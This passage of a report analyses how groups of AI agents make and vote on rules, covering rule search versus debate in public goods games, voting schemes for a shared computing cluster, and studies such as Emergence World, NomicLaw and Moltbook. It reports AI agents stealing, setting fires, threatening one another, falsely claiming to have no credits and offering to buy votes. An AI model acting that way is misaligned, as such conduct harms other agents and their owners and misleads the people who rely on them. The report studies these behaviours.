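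The run-by-run results in the paper's appendix reproduce these averages but reveal a problem with the gridworld. The main text gives a maximum survival rate of one third in all three environments. But the gridworld's Overseer removes an agent every ten turns, so none are left after an 80-turn game. The appendix records zero survival in every gridworld run, which lowers the highest possible score from 0.6 to 0.5. The gridworld rulebook also has the same seven rules as the earlier project's rulebook, in the same order and almost the same words. The earlier project's search started from the hostile rulebook, whereas Niranjani and colleagues describe both debate and search as starting from scratch. The public goods game is therefore the cleaner comparison of the two methods.

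### What a contribution is worth

In a public goods game, the organiser multiplies everything in the pool by a fixed number *m* and divides the result equally among the players. With six players and ten tokens each, a player who contributes *c* tokens earns

10 − *c* + (*m*/6) × (total contributions)

Each contributed token therefore earns *m* tokens for the group but only *m*/6 for the player who gave it. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) explains that, in general, this creates a social dilemma when *m* is between 1 and the number of players. Each player does best by keeping everything, even though the group does best if everyone contributes.

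| Tokens earned per round | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Everyone keeps 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One player keeps 10 while five contribute | 22.5 | 16.25 |
| Each of those five contributors | 12.5 | 6.25 |

At a multiplier of 1.5, a rule that makes everyone contribute raises each player's income from 10 to 15 and stops anyone from earning 22.5 at the others' expense. At 0.75, the same rule cuts everyone's income by a quarter, because the pool pays out less than the players put in. There is no dilemma to solve, since keeping the tokens is best for each player and for the group.

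The searched rulebook for this game has three rules. Players must contribute all ten tokens every round, spend one token to punish a player who gave less in the previous round, and announce that they will contribute fully. The search had found these rules at a multiplier of 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues kept the rulebook unchanged while they lowered the multiplier:

| Multiplier | No rules | Debate | Search |
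|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The searched rules went from best to worst because the agents kept obeying them. The productivity score understates the damage because it measures the players' average wealth as a fraction of what full contribution would have earned them, and that benchmark falls with the multiplier. The score for the searched rules stayed at about 0.47 while the income they produced halved, from 15 tokens a round to 7.5.

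### Did the debated rules adapt?

Debate outperformed having no rules at each of the three multipliers, and Niranjani and colleagues conclude that agents who write their own rules respond to the incentives they face. The appendix gives reasons to doubt this. One is that the main text gives a *p*-value below 0.025 for all three comparisons, but the appendix gives 0.037 at a multiplier of 0.75.

A more serious reason is that the published scores contradict the reported punishment figures. The appendix defines conflict in this game as the share of the token budget that players spend on punishment, and its tables report no conflict in any run. In one run without rules at a multiplier of 1, productivity was 0.643 and a third of the players survived. With no conflict, the formula gives a score of 0.4215, but the published score is 0.416. The difference corresponds to about 66 tokens spent on punishment.

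This is easy to check when the multiplier is 1, because each token put into the pool returns one token to the group and so contributions cannot change the players' total wealth. Yet agents without rules ended with 13 per cent less wealth than agents under the searched rules. Punishment can account for the loss, because each token spent on it destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. The scores imply that agents spent an average of about 58 punishment tokens per run without rules and 11 with debate. At four tokens destroyed for each one spent, this matches the missing wealth in both conditions almost exactly.

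The same arithmetic, applied to the other multipliers, gives an estimate of how much the players contributed:

| Estimated share of tokens contributed | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 14% | 1% |
| Debate | 34% | 35% |

These estimates come from rounded figures and could be off by a few percentage points, but the pattern is clear. Agents with debated rules contributed about a third of their tokens whether this created wealth or destroyed it. Agents with no rules adapted much better, contributing almost nothing once contributing became wasteful. Debate still scored higher, at 0.75, because its agents spent about 16 tokens per run punishing one another, compared with 72 for agents without rules.

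The debated rules fit this reading. Seven of the ten debates in the main public goods runs adopted a minimum contribution, which raises contributions at any multiplier. Writing rules together seems to have made the agents less hostile, but there is little sign that it made them notice when a rule had become harmful.

### Why no debate produced a rule to punish

Niranjani and colleagues found that none of the 30 debates in their main comparison produced a proposal for agents to pay to punish one another, although the searched rulebook for the public goods game contained such a rule. They argue that this is because a group that governs itself is reluctant to adopt sanctions against its own members, while an outside search has no members to protect.

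The debated rules count against this explanation. The paper's table marks 29 of the 30 debates as having adopted penalties for members, although the accompanying text gives the figure as "roughly half". A typical rule cut the resource share of anyone who contributed too little. The agents were willing to write penalties for one another, but they never wrote a rule that made one agent punish another at a loss to itself. They left penalties to the system, which did not carry them out.

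Several features of the experiment could have produced the same result without any reluctance:

- Only the public goods game had a punishment action, so 20 of the 30 debates took place in environments without one. In the gridworld, the nearest equivalent was to attack or steal.
- The prompt for the search explained what punishment costs and what it does, and gave the scoring formula. The prompt that asked agents for amendments mentioned neither, although the agents had read about punishment in their instructions for playing the game.
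- Punishing costs wealth, and the Overseer removes the poorest player. An agent that proposed compulsory punishment might have been legislating its own removal.
- The table classifies rules that the agents adopted, using keywords. A proposal that failed would not appear in it. This matters because, in the fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents often drafted laws that removed a named member but passed only 1.6 per cent of them.

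Self-governing groups of people sometimes choose sanctions. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people moved voluntarily to groups that allowed punishment, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gives language-model agents a similar choice. If reluctance to use sanctions explains the result, it may be specific to GPT-OSS-120B in groups of six. Repeating the debates with other models and larger groups would test this, provided the lawmakers received the same information as the search.

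It is also doubtful that the missing rule lowered the debating agents' scores much, although Niranjani and colleagues write that it explains much of the gap between debate and search. Judging by the scores, agents under the searched rules spent almost nothing on punishment, since nearly everyone obeyed the order to contribute ten tokens. The threat of punishment may have kept them contributing, but nobody tested whether contributions would fall without that rule. Agents with no rules punished the most, and at a multiplier of 1.5 they had the lowest scores.

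Punishment may work less well on language models than on people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that allowing players to punish one another raised human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among language-model agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The searched rulebook's success is therefore more likely due to its plain instruction to contribute everything than to punishment.

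### Who chooses the score

A search finds whatever its score rewards, and in both projects the researchers chose the score. The weights matter less than what the score leaves out. In the first project, the searched rules scored higher than the general principles under all 27 combinations of weights the researchers tried. But survival was the same in every public goods run, so it could not be used to tell rulebooks apart. The formula also does not measure how evenly the gains are spread, so a rulebook that enriched one team at the other's expense could score as well as one that treated them alike.

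The cluster's firms would face this problem as soon as they commissioned a search. Suppose firm A's jobs take 5 units of computing each, B's take 10 and C's take 25. Each firm is guaranteed 25 of the 100 daily units. The firms decide to score rulebooks by jobs completed per day, which sounds neutral.

| | Units for A | Units for B | Units for C | Jobs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.3 |
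| Best for the score | 50 | 25 | 25 | 13.5 |

The search would give every spare unit to A, because A's jobs are the smallest. If the score counted units of useful work instead, both divisions would score equally well. The choice of score therefore settles much of the dispute over quotas before the search begins, and the firms should treat it as a reserved rule.

Letting the agents write the draft would not remove the problem. If five votes out of nine were enough, firm A's five agents could pass the same division without any search. But C can at least read a written score and object to it in advance.

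### A searched draft that agents amend

Niranjani and colleagues propose combining the two methods. A search would give the agents specific, tested rules before they start work, and the agents would then amend those rules as incentives and other conditions change. In the cluster, a search could find a good queue order for a typical month, and the agents could revise it when one firm's workload changed.

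Nobody appears to have tested this combination yet. In the closest experiment so far, Hwang, Choi and Lee (*Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, October 2026) let teams of agents revise their own constitution, roles and instructions after each batch of work. The old and new versions of the team then attempted the same 20 problems, and the revisions lapsed if the new version did clearly worse. For example, if the old version solved ten problems, the revisions stayed if the new version solved at least nine.

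This safeguard is useful for amendments, but it differs from the proposed hybrid. The teams did not start from a searched rulebook, and their members shared one goal, so they had no conflicting interests to settle. The experiment also shows that a single amendment is hard to judge. When Hwang and colleagues ran an unchanged team twice, about a third of the outcomes differed. They had to set a loose threshold because a strict one would rarely have caught a harmful revision.

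The hybrid also depends on agents noticing when a rule found by search no longer works, and the public goods results give little evidence that they can. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the searched rulebook at a multiplier of 1.5, lowering the multiplier to 0.75 halfway through, and counting how many rounds of voting the agents need to repeal "contribute everything". The agents might never repeal it, because a rule to contribute sounds cooperative and the harm shows up only in the totals.

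Another option is to have a specialist amend the rules. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a company and three labourers under laws written by a separate legislator. All of them ran on the same language model. At set intervals, the legislator reviewed the lawsuits filed, especially those no existing law covered, and added, changed or repealed laws. The labourers' welfare averaged 67.5 points under this system and 58.8 with no law, though Wang and colleagues ran only six simulations of each and the results varied widely. The labourers could complain but had no vote on how the legislator responded.

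In a game this simple, a person could have avoided the failure by writing one conditional rule: contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1, and otherwise keep everything. If the agents obeyed it, this rule would match the rulebook found by search at a multiplier of 1.5 and reach the maximum score of 0.6 at 0.75. Nothing in the search favored this rule, because every simulation used the same multiplier. Firms that commission a search can reduce this risk by testing each candidate under several levels of demand and recording with each rule the conditions it was tested under. The agents would then know when to call a vote, even if they could not tell from their own results that something was wrong.

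## Deciding who votes and what their agreement is worth

Someone has to vote on a rule before it binds anyone, whether the agents or a search program drafted it. In the computing cluster, the voters could be the nine agents or the three firms that own them. The reserved rules guarantee each firm 25 of the 100 daily units, so the voters decide what happens to the other 25.

### Three ways to count the cluster's votes

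Suppose that each firm's agents vote together and that a simple majority is enough to pass a rule. The cluster could count agents, count firms, or require a majority of both:

| Who supports the proposal | One vote per agent | One vote per firm | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Passes (5 of 9) | Fails (1 of 3) | Fails |
| A and B | Passes (8 of 9) | Passes (2 of 3) | Passes |
| A and C | Passes (6 of 9) | Passes (2 of 3) | Passes |
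| B and C | Fails (4 of 9) | Passes (2 of 3) | Fails |

With one vote per agent, A's five agents decide everything alone and could take all the spare units. The argument for counting agents is that a firm with more agents probably has more work affected by the rules. But A chooses how many agents it runs, and adding another copy of a program costs almost nothing. B could end A's majority by registering one more agent, since five votes out of ten are not enough, and A could restore it minutes later by adding another of its own.

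Something similar happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts operating the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If those agents had been voting on laws, a few people with a simple script could have outvoted everyone else.

Giving each firm one vote removes this incentive. B and C could now outvote A and split the spare units, leaving A with 25 and taking 37.5 each. This method suits decisions whose costs fall on firms, and it gives C a real say, but A may object if it pays for most of the cluster. Each firm's agents also need a way to settle on its single vote. If each firm follows the majority of its own agents, two of B's agents and C's only agent could pass a rule that the other six oppose.

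Counting owners also requires knowing who they are. Three firms with a contract can check this easily, but an open platform cannot. On Moltbook, a person claims an agent by posting from an account on X. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted 106,916 such owners, only eight of whom had more than one agent. But 71 per cent of the owners' accounts had a default picture and no biography, so they may not all belong to different people. Anyone who can open many accounts can still collect many votes when votes are counted by owner.

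A double majority requires more than half of the agents and more than half of the firms. A then needs one partner to pass anything, but B and C can pass nothing without A. C has one agent and B has three, but they have equal influence because either can be the second firm that A needs. A can also make B and C compete to be its partner. If B asks for half the spare units in return for its support, A can offer C a third of them instead.

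A's veto depends on its five agents voting together. If one sided with B and C, the proposal would have the support of five agents and two firms and would pass. The veto also depends on how many agents each firm runs. If B registered two more, B and C would hold six votes out of eleven and could act without A. If B registered three instead, it would have its own veto, because A and C would hold only six votes out of twelve. A double majority therefore needs a fixed number of votes for each firm, however many agents it runs.

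One vote per firm is the easiest method to defend for dividing the spare units, since the firms bear the result. A double majority makes sense if A contributes more than the others and would not join without some protection. One vote per agent is hard to justify for anything that divides resources between firms.

### What nine similar votes are worth

Besides protecting interests, a vote can help a group find out whether a rule will work. Suppose nine agents vote on a new queue order that should shorten waiting times for everyone. Nine independent judgements would be much better evidence than one, but if all nine agents run on the same language model, they are likely to overlook the same flaws.

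A standard statistical formula measures how much this matters. Record each vote as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let *v* be its variance, a measure of how much it varies from one proposal to the next. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' votes, which is 0 when the votes are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. The variance of the total of *n* votes has a part from each vote and a part from each pair:

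*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*

Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average vote:

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent votes would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the *n* correlated ones:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For nine agents whose votes have a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.8) = 9/7.4, or about 1.2. If each agent is equally likely to vote either way, a correlation of 0.8 means that any two agents agree nine times out of ten.

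| Correlation between votes | Effective votes from 9 agents | Effective votes from 90 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the number of agents grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.8 it never exceeds 1.25.

A unanimous vote is less reliable when agents share the same reasoning. Suppose nine agents vote, and each misjudges one proposal in ten. If they judged independently, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 400 million times. But suppose that on 80 per cent of proposals all the agents reason the same way and reach the same answer, and that they judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then 0.8, and a unanimous verdict is wrong about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single agent.

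The relevant correlation is between the agents' mistakes, since nine agents that all approve an obviously good rule may simply be right. To measure this, the firms could test the agents on proposals whose effects the firms already know from simulation, and count how often the agents go wrong on the same ones. The firms could also have the agents vote at the same time, without seeing one another's votes. This would stop the agents from copying one another but would not correct flaws in a model they share.

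The formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally similar, which is unlikely in the cluster. A's five agents probably share a model, instructions and an employer. In the extreme case, each firm's agents always vote alike and the three firms judge independently. Counting every agent then gives the firms' opinions weights of 5, 3 and 1, so the effective number of votes is (5 + 3 + 1)² / (5² + 3² + 1²) = 81/35, or about 2.3. Counting each firm once gives 3. Three votes would therefore give the cluster more information than nine, because the nine count A's opinion five times.

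### Five towns under one voting rule

The most detailed record of similar agents voting comes from Emergence World, the simulated town in which agents could pass any rule with 70 per cent support. Akkil and colleagues ran five versions of the town for 15 days each. In each of four versions, all ten agents ran on a single model. The fifth had three Grok agents, three Gemini, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini.

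Everything else was the same at the start. Agents had to go to the town hall to vote, and an administrator program carried out whatever passed. They lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by presenting their work to the others, receive as gifts or steal. They could also punch one another and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited both, as well as stealing.

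The outcomes differed enormously. The crime counts below come from the summary that Akkil and colleagues published on their company's website:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | Between 55% and 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | Accounts differ |
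| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | Around 55% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The paper's breakdown of crimes in the mixed town adds up to 237, not 352. The paper also describes approval among the Grok agents as high, while the website gives a range of 55 to 85 per cent. The differences between the towns are large enough to remain despite these discrepancies.

In the Claude town, 98 per cent of the 332 votes on 58 proposals were in favour, even though the designers had tried to prevent this. Every agent's instructions included the advice "do not simply vote 'for' everything". The ten agents also had different jobs, some of which called for conflict. The "conflict mediator" was supposed to challenge agreement in public, and the "risk researcher" was supposed to propose controversial laws. Giving copies of one model different job descriptions seems to have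 done little to make them vote differently.

The figure probably understates disagreement, however. A proposal needed support from seven of the ten agents, including its proposer, so it passed automatically once six others had voted for it. On the first day, the Claude agents passed twelve measures this way, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that research claims be testable. Over the whole run, proposals received an average of 5.7 recorded votes, as one would expect if most votes ended with the sixth supporter, before the other three agents had voted. The record may therefore look the same whether a proposal had ten supporters or seven supporters and three opponents.

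A high approval rate also does not show how correlated the votes are. If ten agents each approve 98 per cent of proposals, the overall rate is 98 per cent whether they vote independently or always vote alike. The difference is whether the rare votes against fall on the same proposals. Akkil and colleagues have released the individual votes, so other researchers could check, but seven votes against are too few for a precise estimate of the correlation.

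### The "healthy" range of agreement

Akkil and colleagues call an approval rate of 55 to 85 per cent healthy, because there is enough agreement to pass proposals and enough dissent to suggest real debate. They associate lower rates with gridlock and higher rates with rubber-stamping. They chose these limits themselves and give no evidence that towns within the healthy range are governed better.

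The paper's own results count against the healthy band. The Gemini town was inside the band and had 683 crimes, while the Claude town was well outside it and had none. The paper classifies the Claude town's voting as rubber-stamping but its overall outcome as "stable deliberative governance". The band also fits poorly with the voting rule. A town where every proposal won 60 per cent of the votes would count as healthy but never pass anything, because the threshold was 70 per cent.

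A group's approval rate depends on what its agents propose as well as how carefully they vote. A group that discusses its drafts and drops the bad ones will approve most of what remains. A better test of how carefully agents vote would be to add some harmful proposals and count how many they reject. In the cluster, the firms could add a rule that wastes 20 units a day. If all nine agents approved it, their other unanimous votes would be weak evidence that those rules were good.

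Akkil and colleagues also publish figures from only one run of each town, which they considered representative. Repeated runs ended similarly, but readers cannot tell how much the Claude agents' 98 per cent approval rate varied between them. The ten agents in a town do not count as ten repetitions, because they share a model and constantly affect one another. One published observation per town is too little to rank the models. The study also used cheaper models rather than the developers' strongest.

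### Does mixing models help?

Disagreement alone did not make the mixed town govern itself well. Using different models is one remedy if agreement between similar agents is weak evidence, and the mixed town did produce more disagreement. Its agents cast more votes than those in any other town and had an approval rate close to the gridlock band, but seven of them died.

Mixing models also changed how agents behaved. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. One Claude agent behaved slightly worse in the mixed town. Its counterpart in the Claude town had no recorded crimes in 1,826 actions, but after a Gemini agent had burned down its home and the library twice, the agent in the mixed town threatened that agent and stole from it twice. A firm that tests its agent among copies of itself may therefore learn little about how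 it will act, or vote, among other firms' agents.

In the towns' records, Akkil and colleagues found about 25 offers to buy votes in the Grok town alone, but they could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. One was an exchange of votes, and the other was a payment that the recipient refunded. Lying was more common. Although agents in the Claude town agreed on nearly every law, the researchers confirmed 18 messages there in which agents asked for credits by falsely claiming to have none.

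Hota and Jokinen (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *NomicLaw*, an experiment named after the game Nomic. Agents receive a legal dilemma about AI, such as who is responsible for a self-driving car's collision. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which can be its own. The agent whose proposal wins gets ten points. If the vote is tied or every agent votes for itself, they get five points each. The agents represent nobody and the rules they pass have no effect, so the experiment is about voting habits rather than self-government with real consequences.

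Hota and Jokinen compared groups of five agents that all used the same model with a mixed group of ten agents that each used a different model. They ran each same-model group once on each of four dilemmas, and the mixed group six times on each. They measured the self-vote rate, the share of rounds in which an agent votes for its own proposal. In the mixed group, this ranged from 3 per cent for Gemma 3 to 44 per cent for Llama 3. In same-model groups, it reached 74 per cent for Qwen 3 and 87 per cent for Llama 2.

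They also measured how agents formed coalitions:

| Measure | Same model, 5 agents | Ten models, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a vote it received in the previous round | 45% | 16% |
| Joins or leaves the winning bloc between rounds | 36% | 39% |
| Stays with the winning bloc after first joining | 53% | 55% |
| Changes its vote between rounds | 43% | 72% |

Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models makes agents less insular and their coalitions more fluid. The coalition figures barely support the claim about fluidity, because the two rows on winning blocs differ by only two or three percentage points, while individual agents varied by about 30.

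The groups also differed in size, which explains some of the other gaps. An agent voting at random would vote for itself, or return a given agent's vote, 20 per cent of the time in a group of five and 10 per cent in a group of ten. Agents returned votes 2.3 times as often as chance would predict in same-model groups and 1.6 times as often in mixed ones. That is still a real difference, but it is much smaller than the gap between the raw rates of 45 and 16 per cent.

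One of the reported differences between same-model and mixed groups comes only from group size. Hota and Jokinen measure how densely votes connect a group and find 25 per cent in same-model groups and 11 per cent in mixed ones. They interpret the higher figure as a sign of closer mutual support. But each agent casts one vote, so however the agents vote, a group of five has five votes among 20 possible links, or 25 per cent, and a group of ten has ten votes among 90, or 11 per cent.

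The scoring may also have encouraged self-voting. The group earns 25 points when all five agents vote for themselves, but only 10 when a round has a winner. Self-voting could therefore be a way to raise the group's score rather than a sign of selfishness, and copies of one model may settle into it more easily. The five copies may also have written nearly the same rule, so it made little difference which one they chose. Hota and Jokinen did not test whether the proposals really differed. Running same-model groups of ten under a scoring rule that rewards agreement would help separate these explanations.

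The mixed groups provide firmer evidence about influence. Every agent had one vote, but DeepSeek-R1's proposals won 21 of the 120 rounds, while Llama 3's and Gemma 3's won one each. Thirty rounds had no winner. Equal votes don't give agents equal influence over what passes, at least when they also write the proposals. In the cluster, a firm could gain an advantage by choosing a more persuasive model, and limiting the number of votes wouldn't prevent this.

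Different models are still worth having if they make different mistakes, but the firms should measure this on test proposals rather than assume it because the models come from different developers.

### Who was governing Moltbook

Moltbook is the closest thing to a live test of how agents organise themselves among strangers. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, but only AI agents are supposed to post. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets people keep an agent running on their own computer. Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity. *Agents in the Wild*, an analysis of the first nine days, describes the agents as spontaneously developing governance and economies within three to five days.

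Li tested how much of this activity was spontaneous. An OpenClaw agent normally wakes on a schedule, so it should post at fairly regular intervals if left alone and at irregular ones if a person prompts it. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, about 27 per cent posted regularly enough to suggest autonomy, 37 per cent posted irregularly enough to suggest human prompting, and the rest fell in between.

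Li then looked for the first agent to post each of six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos. None of the themes came from a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from agents with irregular timing, one from an agent in the middle group, and two from agents with too few posts to classify.

Timing is an imperfect guide to whether a person is prompting an agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their 40-day study and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Yet many of these agents left less than a minute between actions, too little time for a person to be typing, so they were probably running scripts that worked in bursts. Some of the activity that Li's method attributes to human prompting may therefore be automated, although a person still has to write and start such a script.

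Li found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of all comments, almost all of them on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a single operator. If so, anyone who treated the comments as a sign of public opinion would have given one person's software about a third of the weight.

None of the six themes Li traced was a set of rules, so the tracing doesn't show who started the talk of governance. But it gives a good reason to check where that talk came from before accepting it as evidence of self-government. Statistical resemblance to human communities doesn't establish self-government either. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers about 185,000 active agents, finds patterns familiar from human communities in how activity and popularity are distributed, but scripts and prompted agents contribute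 to those patterns too.

The agents' votes on Moltbook carried little information. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97 per cent of comments received no upvotes. Posts received about 3.2 million upvotes and only 19,000 downvotes, so more than 99 per cent of their votes were positive. A post's length had almost no relation to its score. The votes only ranked posts, but a platform that used them to make rules would have approved nearly everything.

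### The rules Moltbook's agents could not vote on

Moltbook did have rules that changed behaviour, but its operators wrote them. They keep three instruction files on the company's server that list what agents can do, what they must not do and which steps to take at each visit. From early February 2026, agents fetched the list of steps every 30 minutes and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to these files in archived copies and compared activity before and after each.

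When the operators limited what new agents could do on their first day, average activity that day fell by 88 per cent, from about 33 actions to 4. When they told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48 per cent. Not every change worked as planned. After the operators introduced a puzzle to verify new posts and relaxed the advice on following other agents, daily posts rose by 160 per cent and the share of spam nearly doubled.

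These comparisons have no control group, and the platform was changing quickly. The week before the limits on new agents included a day with 2.2 million comments, which may have inflated the starting figure. Only four days of data followed the instruction about needless posting. Still, several large shifts came soon after the operators edited a file, and no vote among the agents had a comparable effect.

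Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents follow steps but ignore advice. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but only the last revision made this a step. Comment upvotes then rose by about 11 per cent, though the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The evidence for limits on activity is much stronger than the evidence for this difference between steps and advice.

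In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) also finds that the network built around OpenClaw has plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. Ruan checked the network against 64 functions derived from a sociological theory and found at most 19 per cent of them present. The percentage depends heavily on the choice of theory, but the general finding fits what Zerhoudi and colleagues observed.

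Control of Moltbook's real rules then changed hands without a vote by the agents. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Days later, Moltbook revised its terms of service. Digital Today reports that the new terms grant agents no legal rights and make users fully responsible for what their agents do. People who had let their agents act freely were now responsible for the results, under rules that neither they nor their agents controlled.

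The cluster could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose firm A maintains a shared guide that all nine agents read before they vote. A could add advice to prefer rules that let the cluster complete the most jobs, which would favour A because its jobs are the smallest. B's and C's agents might then vote for A's proposals even though each firm controls its own vote. The firms should therefore treat shared instructions as reserved rules, record every change to them, and let each firm give its own agents private instructions that take priority when they vote.

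## Setting the size of the majority

Once the group knows who votes, it has to decide how many voters must agree before a rule passes. With nine voters, the number could be anything from one to nine. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock find no general reason to prefer the familiar simple majority, which here would be five. They treat the size of the majority as something to calculate, and remark that 51 per cent of the voters does not seem much better than 49 per cent.

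### Two costs that pull in opposite directions

The calculation is from the point of view of one voter who does not know which side of future decisions it will be on. Let *k* be the number of votes a rule needs.

The external cost, or expected harm to this voter from decisions made without their agreement, is highest when *k* is 1, because anyone can then act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense. Each resident gets the full benefit of a better street but pays only a small part of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. Each extra vote required stops some decisions the voter would have opposed, and the external cost falls to zero under unanimity.

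The decision cost rises with *k*, and steeply near unanimity. When five votes out of nine are enough, the others can replace a voter who asks too much for its support. When all nine are needed, the others cannot replace anyone, so every voter has a reason to bargain hard.

The best *k* is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock drew the curves without numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that nine agents belong to nine different owners, and that the costs in units of computing are:

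external cost = 100(1 − *k*/9)²

decision cost = 0.5*k*²

The last two columns show what happens if machine negotiation reduces the decision cost to 0.1*k*².

| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Cheaper decision cost | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 0.5 | 79.5 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
| 2 | 60.5 | 2.0 | 62.5 | 0.4 | 60.9 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 4.5 | 48.9 | 0.9 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 30.9 | 8.0 | 38.9 | 1.6 | 32.5 |
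| 5 | 19.8 | 12.5 | 32.3 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 18.0 | **29.1** | 3.6 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 6.4 | **7.6** |
| 9 | 0.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Six votes are best at the original decision cost, and eight when negotiation is easier. For any decision cost of the form *ck*², the sum is lowest at *k* = 900/(100 + 81*c*), which gives 6.4 and 8.3 in these two cases before rounding. Unanimity is best when *c* is below about 0.07.

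The group can also use the totals to decide whether to have a common rule at all. If letting each agent go its own way costs a voter 35 units, a common rule is worthwhile at the original decision cost only if passing it takes between five and eight votes. If it costs a voter only 25 units, no size of majority makes a common rule worthwhile unless the decision cost falls.

Rae (1969) doubted in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* that the two costs can be added on a single scale. The doubt is less serious for a computing cluster than for a country, because a delay and a bad quota can both be measured by the computing they waste. A missed deadline or a leaked file is harder to measure in those terms.

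### How cheaply agents agree

The case for a larger majority among agents rests on cheap negotiation, and the experiments give mixed evidence of it.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested whether 36 agents in a network could agree on red or blue. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue. An agent earned 20 pence if everyone chose its favourite, 15 pence if everyone chose the other colour, and nothing if they were still divided after 50 rounds. Agents therefore always earned more by giving way than by failing to agree. Six older open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6 per cent), while ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180 (71 per cent). People in similar experiments reached agreement between 18 and 95 per cent of the time.

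The newer model gave up its favourite colour more readily when most of its neighbours had chosen the other. But it never succeeded when the agents were grouped in tight cliques and could not send messages. Nine agents that can all see one another's votes have an easier task in that respect, but choosing real rules is harder because there are more than two options.

Agents can fail to agree even when they have no conflicting preferences. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of small Qwen3 models could settle on one number when no agent had a stake in which. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen, and most failures occurred because the group ran out of time. Warning the larger of the models that some agents might be malicious cut its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, though none were malicious.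 A firm that tells its agent to distrust the others may be making it harder for the whole group to decide. Models this small are a poor guide to what current ones can do, so these figures don't predict how the agents in use will perform, but they are a reason to test them.

Quick agreement is also common. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three copies of Llama 3 discussed exam questions until enough of them agreed, which took 1.42 rounds on average. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority made little difference to accuracy. The agents shared the goal of answering correctly, so the experiment does not show how long they would take to agree on how to divide something. Their readiness to agree caused trouble under another voting method, which let each agent approve any number of answers. They often approved all of them, and 59 per cent of discussions under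 this method ended without a decision.

An agent that agrees too easily lowers the decision cost but weakens the protection that a large majority is meant to give. Unanimity reduces external cost to zero only if voters who would lose from a proposal refuse it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares groups of agents with human groups that worked on a logic puzzle. Between 24 and 57 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, depending on how the researchers counted silent members. The simulated groups agreed more often than the human groups did.

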